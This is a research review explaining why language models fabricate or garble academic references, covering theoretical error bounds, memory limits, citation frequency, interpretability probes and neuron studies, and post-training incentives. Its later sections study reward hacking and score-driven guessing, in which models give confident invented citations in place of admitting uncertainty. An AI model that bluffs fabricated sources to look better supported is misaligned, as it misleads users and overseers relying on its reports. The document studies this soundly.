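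Still, if the share of works seen once is low, the theorem's minimum error rate for references is close to zero. Actual error rates can be much higher than the minimum, and those in the previous section were, so something else must account for many of the errors.

### Departing from the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reduce the theorem to a simpler condition. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that were not in its training data, and the total probability of those statements is its innovation rate. If the training data contain only truths, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because every false statement is outside the data. If truths are also rare, and unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate.

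To prove this, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. At most K of the unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be true, so each has at most a K/U chance of being true. If there are 100 million real works and 100 trillion plausible references that the model has not seen, any particular new reference has at most a one in a million chance of being real. Another theorem in the paper implies that if 10 percent of the model's output consists of new references, then with 99 percent probability at least 9.999 percent of its output is false.

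This is true however well or badly the model is calibrated, and more training data help only if they make the model innovate less. Das and Srivastava also derive a new minimum from the missing mass, which doesn't weaken as the training set grows. But this minimum divides the missing mass by K + 1, so with 100 million real works it is practically zero.

Their experiments are also limited. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a person and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that were new. But failing to sound like a review is very different from citing a paper that doesn't exist, and they leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

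A model can get a reference wrong even when it has information about the paper. If it departs from the record, by changing a co-author or joining two titles, the result is almost certainly false. This work therefore shifts the question to why a model departs from records that appeared several times in its training data.

### Too little memory

One reason may be limited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a memory built from all the true facts and then used to test whether a given statement is one of them. In their model, the true facts are a tiny random subset of the plausible statements, so there is no pattern to exploit. They calculate that recognising every true fact while wrongly accepting a fraction ε of the false statements takes log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per true fact.

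Ten bits per reference would reduce the share of false references accepted to 1 in 1,024, and each further bit would halve it. At ten bits, about a million out of a billion plausible false references would still be accepted.

Guo and Li prove that when a model's memory is too small to hold every fact, the best strategy under the usual training score is to give every true claim high confidence, give some false claims the same confidence, and give the other false claims none. This scores better than forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about all of them. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones given extra training on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

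Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a formula for how many fewer false facts a memory accepts if it may also reject some true ones. With ten bits per reference, allowing the memory to reject half of the real references could cut the share of false ones it accepts from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4 million. A model that often declines to answer could therefore be much more reliable with the same memory. They also show that general rules and individual facts take up the same limited capacity, so a model that uses more of it for grammar or reasoning has less left for page numbers.

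It is harder to judge whether current models lack the space to store references. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that put the capacity of language models at roughly two bits per parameter. If a compressed reference takes 200 bits, a hundred million references would need 20 billion bits. That is more than the 16 billion bits a model with 8 billion parameters could hold, but about 2.5 percent of the capacity of a model with 405 billion parameters.

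A limit on total capacity therefore can't fully explain why large models misremember rarely cited works. Guo and Li reply that the capacity available for one kind of arbitrary fact may be far smaller than the total, because training discourages pure memorisation and favours structured knowledge, which improves predictions more. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much memory a commercial model uses for references. Their theory also concerns recognising a reference, which is easier than writing one from scratch.

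### Too few mentions

Extra capacity is of little use for a record that the model has barely learned. Smith and colleagues tested the effects of model size and topic frequency together by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout in rural areas. Software scored each reference field by field, and a language model judged its relevance. The team used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarship, as a proxy for how much of the training text concerned that topic.

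Across 16 models of known size, the number of parameters explained 42 percent of the variation in quality, and the size of the topic's literature explained another 18 percent. In the fitted curve, ten times as many parameters improve quality about as much as a literature 1,600 times larger. But a larger model did not make up for a small literature. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model tested, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million indexed works, and 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout, which has 32 works.

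Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The real works named by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references in political science, eight of which were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

The evidence for frequency is weaker than the evidence for size, because a small literature gives a model both fewer mentions to learn from and fewer relevant works to name. Even someone with a perfect memory would struggle to list ten good references out of 32 works. Smith co-founded the company whose software graded the references. The other four authors checked the software's grades against human ratings and found that it had never accepted an invented reference, so this conflict of interest probably matters less than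 the choice of topics.

### What GPT-4.1 recalled

Niimi looked at individual papers instead of topics. He asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science subjects, and told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. He checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real work but had wrong details, and 17 matched no known work.

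For 81 of the references to real works, he turned the model's version and the true record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how closely they matched, with 1 as a perfect match. This score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75, so citations accounted for 56 percent of the variation.

A fitted S-shaped curve rose most steeply at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. He also saw fidelity level off near 1 for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. He read this threshold off the plotted data, where the least cited paper in that group had 1,248 citations.

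References to papers with more than 1,200 citations can still be wrong. His examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143 and 12,218 citations. He split the 100 references at the median of 818 citations and gave each reference two points if it was correct and one if it was partly wrong. The published averages of the two halves imply that at least 34 of the references to the 49 most cited papers contained an error. The fidelity measure is lenient because a reference can closely resemble the true record and still have the wrong journal and pages.

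Among the 68 partly wrong references, some fields improved much more than others as citations increased.

| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves from fairly low citation counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves from fairly low citation counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Journal | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
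| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even for famous papers |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even for famous papers |
| Year | 0.04 | No relationship |

Niimi suggests that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but give volumes and pages almost only in reference lists. This fits the idea that each part of a reference must itself be repeated often enough for the model to recall it. To explain the result for years, he proposes that the model guesses when a subject was active. A simpler explanation is that he asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as the sample year in his prompt. All four references in his table of errors are dated 2023, but the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

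The experiment has other limits. It covers one model, one discipline and 100 references, so the thresholds of 90 and 1,200 could easily be different for other models or disciplines. The model also chose the papers, and half of them had more than 818 citations, which leaves little evidence about rarely cited works. Citation counts are only a stand-in for mentions in the training data, which OpenAI has not released. Niimi used Google Scholar because it covers many kinds of source. He collected the counts in October 2025, 16 months after the model's training data ended, so for a fast-growing subject, many of the citations came too late for the model to learn from.

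The most important limit of the 0.75 correlation is that it leaves out all 17 invented references, because a work that doesn't exist has no citation count. It shows only that the model tends to garble real papers more badly when they are cited less. The model may invent a reference when its memory of a real one is even weaker, but the data can't show this, because nobody knows which real paper, if any, an invented reference replaced.

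### Similar records run together

Rarity can't explain errors about the most famous works. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and others, as a 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow and his colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in that journal in 2020. The model combined the first paper's title with the second's journal. The subtitle belongs to neither, but Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who worked on both, also wrote a well-known 2013 survey, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives".

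The 2020 article had 19,612 citations, so it surely appeared often in the model's training data. Niimi counted the reference as a flawed version of that article, though anyone judging by title would call it fabricated. He attributes the error to interference, in which memories of similar records blend.

Niimi borrows the idea from associative memories, networks that complete a stored pattern from a fragment of it. Each stored pattern is like the bottom of a valley, and recall is like a ball rolling downhill from wherever the fragment places it. If two patterns are very similar, their valleys can merge, and the ball stops between the two patterns, at a point that was never stored. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes such false memories in a network of this kind and compares them to hallucinations because they look like meaningful combinations of real facts.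 Niimi acknowledges that this is still an analogy when applied to language models.

Smith and colleagues use a related idea to explain why a model's size and the frequency of mentions both matter. A model has to store more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and recalling one brings up traces of others. Frequent mentions strengthen the signal for a fact, and a larger model has less overlap. If a model stored facts in random directions, two of them would typically overlap by about 10 percent in a space of 100 dimensions and by 1 percent in a space of 10,000. Their data fit this explanation but would fit others too, and they say a proper test would require training models on controlled amounts of text about each subject.

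Greater model size may not help when a popular fact competes directly with a less popular one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that models substituted the popular fact more often as its advantage in popularity grew, and as the models got larger. This need not contradict the finding that larger models recall more references overall, because a larger model may store many more obscure papers and still confuse one with a famous paper that has a similar title.

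## What happens inside the network as it writes a reference

A model writes a blend like the false Goodfellow reference one token at a time, and each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it.

### How one field leads to the next

Suppose a model writes the title first. The probability it gives to the whole reference is then a product, in which the bar means "given":

P(reference) = P(title) × P(authors | title) × P(venue | title, authors) × P(year | title, authors, venue)

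Each factor is itself a product of the probabilities of single tokens. No factor depends on whether the title exists.

After "Generative Adversarial", for example, both "Nets" and "Networks" are likely, because the titles of Goodfellow's two papers differ in that word. The choice hardly affects the meaning, but it determines which venue and year will be correct, and the model can't change it afterward. If the model then adds a subtitle that neither paper has, no list of authors would be correct, but the model still has to continue the reference. Titles nearly always appear next to names in training text, so the most likely continuation is a list of people whose names often appear near the same words. The title and names then make some journals much more likely than others.

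One of the 17 invented references in Niimi's test shows how well the fields can fit together. He asked for papers on tabular transformers, networks that process tables of data, in a format that put the authors first. GPT-4.1 gave four names (Kossen, Probst, Schirrmeister and Bischl), the year 2023, the title "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. Self-attention is the central operation of a transformer, so the title more or less restates the request in the field's vocabulary. The year is the sample year from the prompt, and the journal's name suits the subject. A good fit between the fields of a reference is therefore very weak evidence that the paper exists.

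Most false references also resemble a particular real one. Naser sorted the references that failed his stricter threshold by how closely they resembled real publications. He classed 58.3 percent as probably real, 31 percent as near misses, 4.7 percent as distant chimeras and 6.0 percent as outright fabrications. He concludes that models mostly recall part of a record and reconstruct the rest badly. This is plausible for the first group, but a near miss need not come from any particular record, because on a subject with many papers, a realistic new title will resemble some existing title by chance.

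### Which fields go wrong most often

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured the errors in each field of a reference separately. They asked nine models to write references from memory on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles, with separate requests for 5, 10 and 15 references. This produced 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all.

Their software looked up each reference in the OpenAlex index, by DOI if it had one and otherwise by title, and marked each field right or wrong. If a reference did not fully pass, GPT-5.4-mini then searched the web, because the index might lack a real paper or list a different version of it. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93 percent of them.

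The table gives the percentage of references in which each field was correct when the prompt asked for 15.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, base version | 10.3 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat version | 9.1 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
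| Moonlight-16B | 6.2 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 10.2 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 13.3 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Author lists were the least accurate field for every model and every list length. Arithmetic could explain much of this. If one wrong name makes a list wrong, a model that gets each name right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get a six-author list right only 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, of the time. Leaving aside DOIs, whose accuracy varied widely between models, venues were usually the next least accurate, followed by titles and years, which were about equally accurate. Chen and colleagues say this order holds for every model, but the distilled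 14B model got venues right more often than titles.

Qwen2.5-32B gave a correct DOI in 53.5 percent of references but a correct title in only 40.2 percent, so at least 13 percent had a correct DOI and a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model memorised unusually many identifiers. The scoring may also have contributed. A preprint's DOI is a fixed prefix followed by a number, so a made-up one often belongs to a real preprint. If the software counted any DOI that opened a record as correct and then compared the title with that record, it would mark the invented DOI correct and the title wrong.

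Longer lists were less accurate. When the request grew from 5 references to 15, the share of correct titles from Mistral-Small fell from 52.7 to 34.1 percent. Across all the models, the first two references in a list were the most reliable, and the error rate rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues think models start with the papers they remember best, so later references would be less accurate because the papers are more obscure, not because of their position in the list. The levelling off may explain why Xu's team saw no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30, since most references in all those lists come after the second.

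Citation style had no measurable effect. The gap between any two styles was under four percentage points for every field, and no difference was statistically significant. But the models returned every reference in the same format, with separate slots for the five fields, whatever style the prompt named. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a style changes the order of the fields in running text.

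Three of the models were distilled, meaning they were trained on step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues conclude that distillation harms recall, perhaps by favouring reasoning over memorised facts. The 14B results support this strongly: 10.9 percent of the distilled model's titles were correct, compared with 29.1 percent for the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B. The 32B results are much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues say the distilled model did worse than its ordinary counterpart on every field, but in their figures it did better on authors at all three list lengths, and on years when they asked for five references. It fell behind mostly on DOIs. Ordinary chat training made little difference, judging by the two versions of Qwen3-30B.

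### Why Niimi's order looks different

Chen's team found authors the hardest field and years one of the easiest. Niimi's results seem to contradict this order. He found that first authors were among the first fields to improve as citation counts rose, and that the accuracy of years was unrelated to citation counts.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in scoring. Niimi scored the first author and the co-authors separately. He counted the first author as correct if the surname and initials matched, and the co-authors as correct only if the whole list matched the record at the level of detail the model gave. Chen and colleagues gave the author field a single mark. A reference with the right first author and one wrong co-author would get one success and one failure under Niimi's scoring, and probably a single failure under Chen's.

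For publication years, Niimi reported how accuracy changed with citations, while Chen's team reported how often the year was right. The year can be right fairly often even if its accuracy doesn't depend on citations. For example, if a model has learned only that a subject was active for five years, a random guess within that period is right a fifth of the time. Chen's software also considered how close the years were when it chose which real paper to compare with a reference, which makes a matching year more likely.

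The samples differ too. Niimi compared fields only in the 68 partly wrong references, while Chen's percentages cover all references, including invented ones, which have no correct title. Both studies still found venues and complete author lists harder to get right than titles.

### Signals for familiar names

A model could avoid many invented references if it could detect, before it starts writing, that it has nothing to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, and described it in *Do I Know This Entity?*. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. The team used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break each list down into a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions often correspond to recognisable concepts.

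They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two directions separated known from unknown names in all four categories.

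To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, the team strengthened them. The smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions when they strengthened the "unknown" direction. Strengthening the "known" direction led it to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights reduced refusals much more.

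The directions also affect recall. Attention heads are the parts of a model that copy information from one position in the text to another, and a group of them normally carries facts from a name to the place where the model writes the answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads take less information from the name, even when the name was known. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

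Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested newer models on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and on 240 invented names. The test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. At the last token of the question, before the model answered, the probes separated real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each of four families. A classifier given just the letters reached 0.79, so spelling explains only part of this result.

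When Brzezinka strengthened the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, refusals about obscure and invented athletes fell from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent made-up biographies. Weakening the signal raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal, and at high strength they ruined the text. The experiment covered only 42 athletes in each group, and he derived the familiarity direction from the same athletes. The models he tested from the other three families carried a similar signal but never refused in 1,600 answers each, so a signal of unfamiliarity is not enough to make a model decline.

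### Recognition without recall

A model can also name the wrong paper because the researcher's name is familiar. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, signals for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and signals for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It wrote that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

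Researchers who traced the model's computations found that Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the familiar-name signals. When they suppressed those signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated the same signals for Batson, it invented a paper. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy without being able to recall a paper of his, and recognising him was enough for it to start answering. This is a single example, and the researchers generally had to change the signals by far more than they normally vary, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

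Most requests for references don't name an author. A prompt for five papers on RFM analysis contains only a familiar subject, so little in it would trigger a signal for unfamiliar names, even if the model can recall only two suitable papers. That would fit the jump in errors at the third reference, but these experiments did not test such prompts.

Recognition is also a poor guide to whether an answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two small models 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by whether they depended on an association with the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name and counted an error as dependent if the model's predictions changed more than the average for correct answers. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an error of this kind, because the two names often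 appear together.

Existing detectors separated Llama 3 8B's errors from its correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the errors didn't depend on an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69, at worst no better than guessing, when they did. Errors that depended on an association made up 14 percent of the answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of those about the least popular. The Karpathy answer and the Goodfellow blend look like errors of this kind. If so, a detector that reads internal activity is more likely to catch an invented reference on an obscure subject than a reference that joins a famous author to a famous paper.

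### Reading errors from a finished reference

Chen and colleagues trained probes on references themselves, using Qwen2.5-32B. They fed each finished reference back into the model with a tag around every field and recorded the model's internal activity at the tokens of one field. The probe at each layer used this activity to predict whether the field was wrong. No topic appeared in both the training and test data.

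Within a field, the probes had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. Author errors were the easiest to detect, peaking at layer 46 of 64, and title errors were clearest at the last layer. Probes trained on one field and tested on another had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.59, close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. When they repeated the test on Mistral-Small, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the separation depends at least partly on the model.

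The probe for years casts some doubt on this conclusion. It worked best at layer 2, with an AUC of 0.83, and got slightly worse with depth. At such an early layer, the activity mostly reflects which token is present. The probe could therefore do well by learning that "2023" is wrong more often than "2017", without any information about whether the model had recalled the paper. In Xu's audit, the share of false references did rise steeply with the year the model gave. A rule about years is also useless for judging journals, so probes that relied on such shortcuts would fail to transfer even if the model had no separate error signals. Comparing the probes with a classifier that sees only the text of each field, like the one Brzezinka trained on names, would show how much the internal activity adds.

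The probes also don't show whether the error was detectable before the model wrote the field. Chen and colleagues raise this question, but they recorded activity from fields the model had already written. The timing matters most for obscure papers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the internal signal of whether an answer is true depends mainly on information flowing from the question when the subject is popular, and mainly on the answer the model has just generated when the subject is obscure.

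### Neurons linked to false references

A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. To test that, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons to change. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the output of its layer. The team measured each neuron's share of the layer's output with a score called CETT:

CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ ÷ ‖y‖

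Here a is the activation, ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's pattern, and ‖y‖ is the length of the whole layer's output. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a pattern of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 10, the score is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.1. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 27,648 such neurons each, which gives about 1.77 million scores per token. The team averaged these scores over the tokens of a field.

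They then trained a classifier to predict from these scores whether the field was wrong. To keep the number of neurons small, they added a penalty to its prediction error:

penalty = α × (0.8 × sum of |v| + 0.1 × sum of v²)

Each v is the classifier's weight for one neuron, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum pushes most weights to zero. The second makes the classifier more likely to keep groups of neurons that are active together, instead of picking one neuron from a group arbitrarily. The team repeated the procedure on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60 percent of the runs. They also required a positive weight, meaning that the neuron contributes more when the field is wrong. Between 30 and 224 neurons per field met both criteria, and none did when the team shuffled the labels.

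The method adapts earlier work on trivia questions. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons could be used to predict false answers. In Gemma 3 27B, a classifier using these neurons was right 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for one using the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the predictive neurons tended to make models accept more false premises and follow more harmful instructions, so these neurons may have more to do with compliance in general than with facts.

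Later tests raise doubts about how specific such neurons are. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) could also use such neurons to detect false answers, but 19 of the 22 they selected in one model had activity closely correlated with that of unselected neurons. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately. Chen's repeated selection and second penalty term make the selection more stable, but a neuron that is selected every time may still have close substitutes.

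Findings also differ on how well detectors transfer between subjects. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), Vaddi and Vaddi report that neuron-based detectors had an average AUC of 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and 0.563 on other kinds. Their tasks ranged from trivia to finding security flaws in code, which have little in common. Cavus and colleagues moved a detector from trivia to biomedical questions, a much smaller step, and its AUC was 0.868.

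### Does changing the neurons change the references?

Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by zero to suppress them, or by up to four to amplify them, and had the model write new references. As a control, they suppressed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Each row of the table gives the percentage of references in which one field was correct when they changed the neurons selected for that field.

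| Field | Neurons selected | No change | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | Selected neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

The researchers conclude that these neurons help cause false references and that suppressing them improves accuracy. The evidence for an improvement is weak. Suppressing them raised accuracy by more than six points for titles and authors, but barely changed it for DOIs and lowered it for years and venues. The average gain over the unmodified model was about one point. The paper also reports a larger average of 8.6 points, but that is relative to suppressing random neurons, which lowered accuracy.

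The samples were also small. Each condition covered ten topics, two styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references. The gain for titles amounts to six or seven references. That is little more than one standard error even if the references are treated as independent, which references from the same list are not. In the random control, suppressing at most a few hundred of the 1.77 million neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points. If such a small random change has so large an effect, a gain of six points could easily be unrelated to which neurons the team chose.

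The statistical tests treat the five fields as five observations. If all five move in the same direction, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, however large the changes are. Amplification gave this value, but so did random suppression, which also lowered the values in all five fields. Selected neurons did better than random ones in four fields and practically tied in the fifth. With the tie left out, p is 1/16, or 0.062, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only five fields, this test could hardly have given a convincing result either way.

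The effects also don't match the fields well. Suppressing the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2 percent, almost as much as suppressing the author neurons did. Suppressing the title neurons raised year accuracy by six points, whereas suppressing the year neurons lowered it.

Amplifying the activations fourfold had by far the largest effect, reducing title accuracy to 4.7 percent, a drop too big to be chance. But it also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4 percent, which looks more like a general failure of recall than a fault in titles. Doubling the activations lowered title accuracy by only three points. The output kept its required format 99 percent of the time, so the model had not broken down completely, but a model can format references correctly without recalling any papers.

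Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons, so they can't rule out that any sufficiently strong disturbance would have the same effect. Title accuracy stayed between 63.8 and 80.4 percent when they amplified the neurons for the other fields fourfold, which favours their explanation. But those sets were smaller, so the difference may partly reflect the number of neurons.

Cavus and colleagues found the opposite effect of suppression on trivia questions. When they switched off nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, compared with 48.2 percent when they switched off random neurons. They marked refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer more often instead of making more errors.

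A better test of Chen's claim would amplify random neurons that match the selected ones in layer and usual activity, and would check many more references. It would also cover other models and subjects, because Chen and colleagues changed neurons only in Qwen2.5-32B and only for computer science.

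## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

Brzezinka's tests showed that a network can carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still write a confident answer. Whether a model answers or abstains depends largely on how its developers train it after the initial training on text, and on how they score it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, is the best-known account of both. They revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

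### Writing is harder than judging

The first half of the argument is about base models, which have had only the initial training. It links the task of writing true statements to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the items are references from error-free text and half are false references, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. We count its verdict as "valid" if it gives a reference a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false references, and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

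error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid references. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of real text above it.

This bound combines two kinds of misjudgement. The first is a false reference that the model writes with a probability above the cut-off of 1/E. Each such reference makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. The second is a real reference that falls below the cut-off. The same reasoning applies to these as to works the model has never seen. If they account for 20 percent of ordinary mentions, they make up 10 percent of the test, and about 20 percent of a calibrated model's output will be false.

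The bound applies whatever causes the misjudgements. One cause is that some facts follow no pattern. For such facts, the paper extends Kalai and Vempala's theorem to models that respond to prompts and to training text that contains "I don't know". Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text therefore doesn't remove the minimum error rate.

A model may also answer wrongly because its design can't capture the pattern it needs. A program that predicts each word from the previous two can't tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it is too far back for the program to use. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen. Kalai and colleagues think something similar may explain invented references. They expect most publications to appear repeatedly in training text,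 so they suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They didn't test this with an experiment, but it fits Guo and Li's work on limited memory.

None of this makes invention inevitable, because later training can make a model less calibrated, as reinforcement learning did to GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. For example, a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to all others never invents anything.

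### Learning to answer

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they take pairs of answers and make the one that people or another model preferred more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If nobody checks the references at any of these stages, an answer with three plausible invented references can look better supported than an answer with no references.

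In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi tested three families of open models at these stages. He put 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical studies to 12 versions of the models. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference. He counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its references was.

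On the obscure works, the estimated rate of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 percent for base models to 56.7 percent for the final versions. Most of the rise came early in post-training. Across all the questions, supervised fine-tuning raised the odds of a fabricated answer to 10 times those of the base model, preference training raised them to 17 times, and the last stage did not raise them further. Learning to respond to requests seems to matter more than the final rounds of optimisation.

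The base models weren't more careful, although the base version of OLMo 2 gave a reference in only 5.3 percent of its answers, compared with 76.3 percent for the final version. Chen and colleagues had both versions of another model fill in references and found little difference in accuracy. Post-training probably has much more effect on how readily a model cites than on how well it recalls.

The wording of the request also had a large effect. With no extra instruction, the post-trained models gave a fabricated answer 34.2 percent of the time. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, they did so 73.7 percent of the time. Part of the increase arose because two references offer two chances to be wrong, and the effect shrank considerably when he adjusted for the number of references. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, since the models fabricated 45.5 percent of the time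 when he asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation roughly halved the share of answers with any reference, from 67.7 to 31.9 percent.

These rates are approximate. A language model with web access labelled the doubtful references, and when Naboulsi checked 150 by hand, about a fifth of those labelled fabricated were not fabricated. Asking for citations raised the rate by 25.5 percentage points before he corrected some of the labels, and by 39.5 afterwards.

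Naboulsi wanted to know whether this is reward hacking, in which training improves a score while what the score should measure gets worse. He had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, where bluffing would improve the score most. It didn't, even after he added three more models. A simple classifier that saw only surface features of the references rated the final version's answer above the base model's in 86 percent of pairs, but in only about 52 percent when both answers had the same number of references. A reward that counts sources without checking them would therefore favour post-trained answers, but he has no evidence that the developers used such a reward. He concedes that instruction-following could explain his results equally well.

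### How scoring rewards guessing

The second half of OpenAI's paper suggests why developers haven't trained models to stop guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs three, and abstaining scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

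p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75 percent. At 80 percent confidence, answering earns 0.2 points on average, and at 60 percent it loses 0.6. In general, a penalty of L makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75 percent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.)

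Suppose a model can generate ten candidate references for a topic, and their chances of being correct are 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent.

| What the model lists | Expected real references | Expected false references | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
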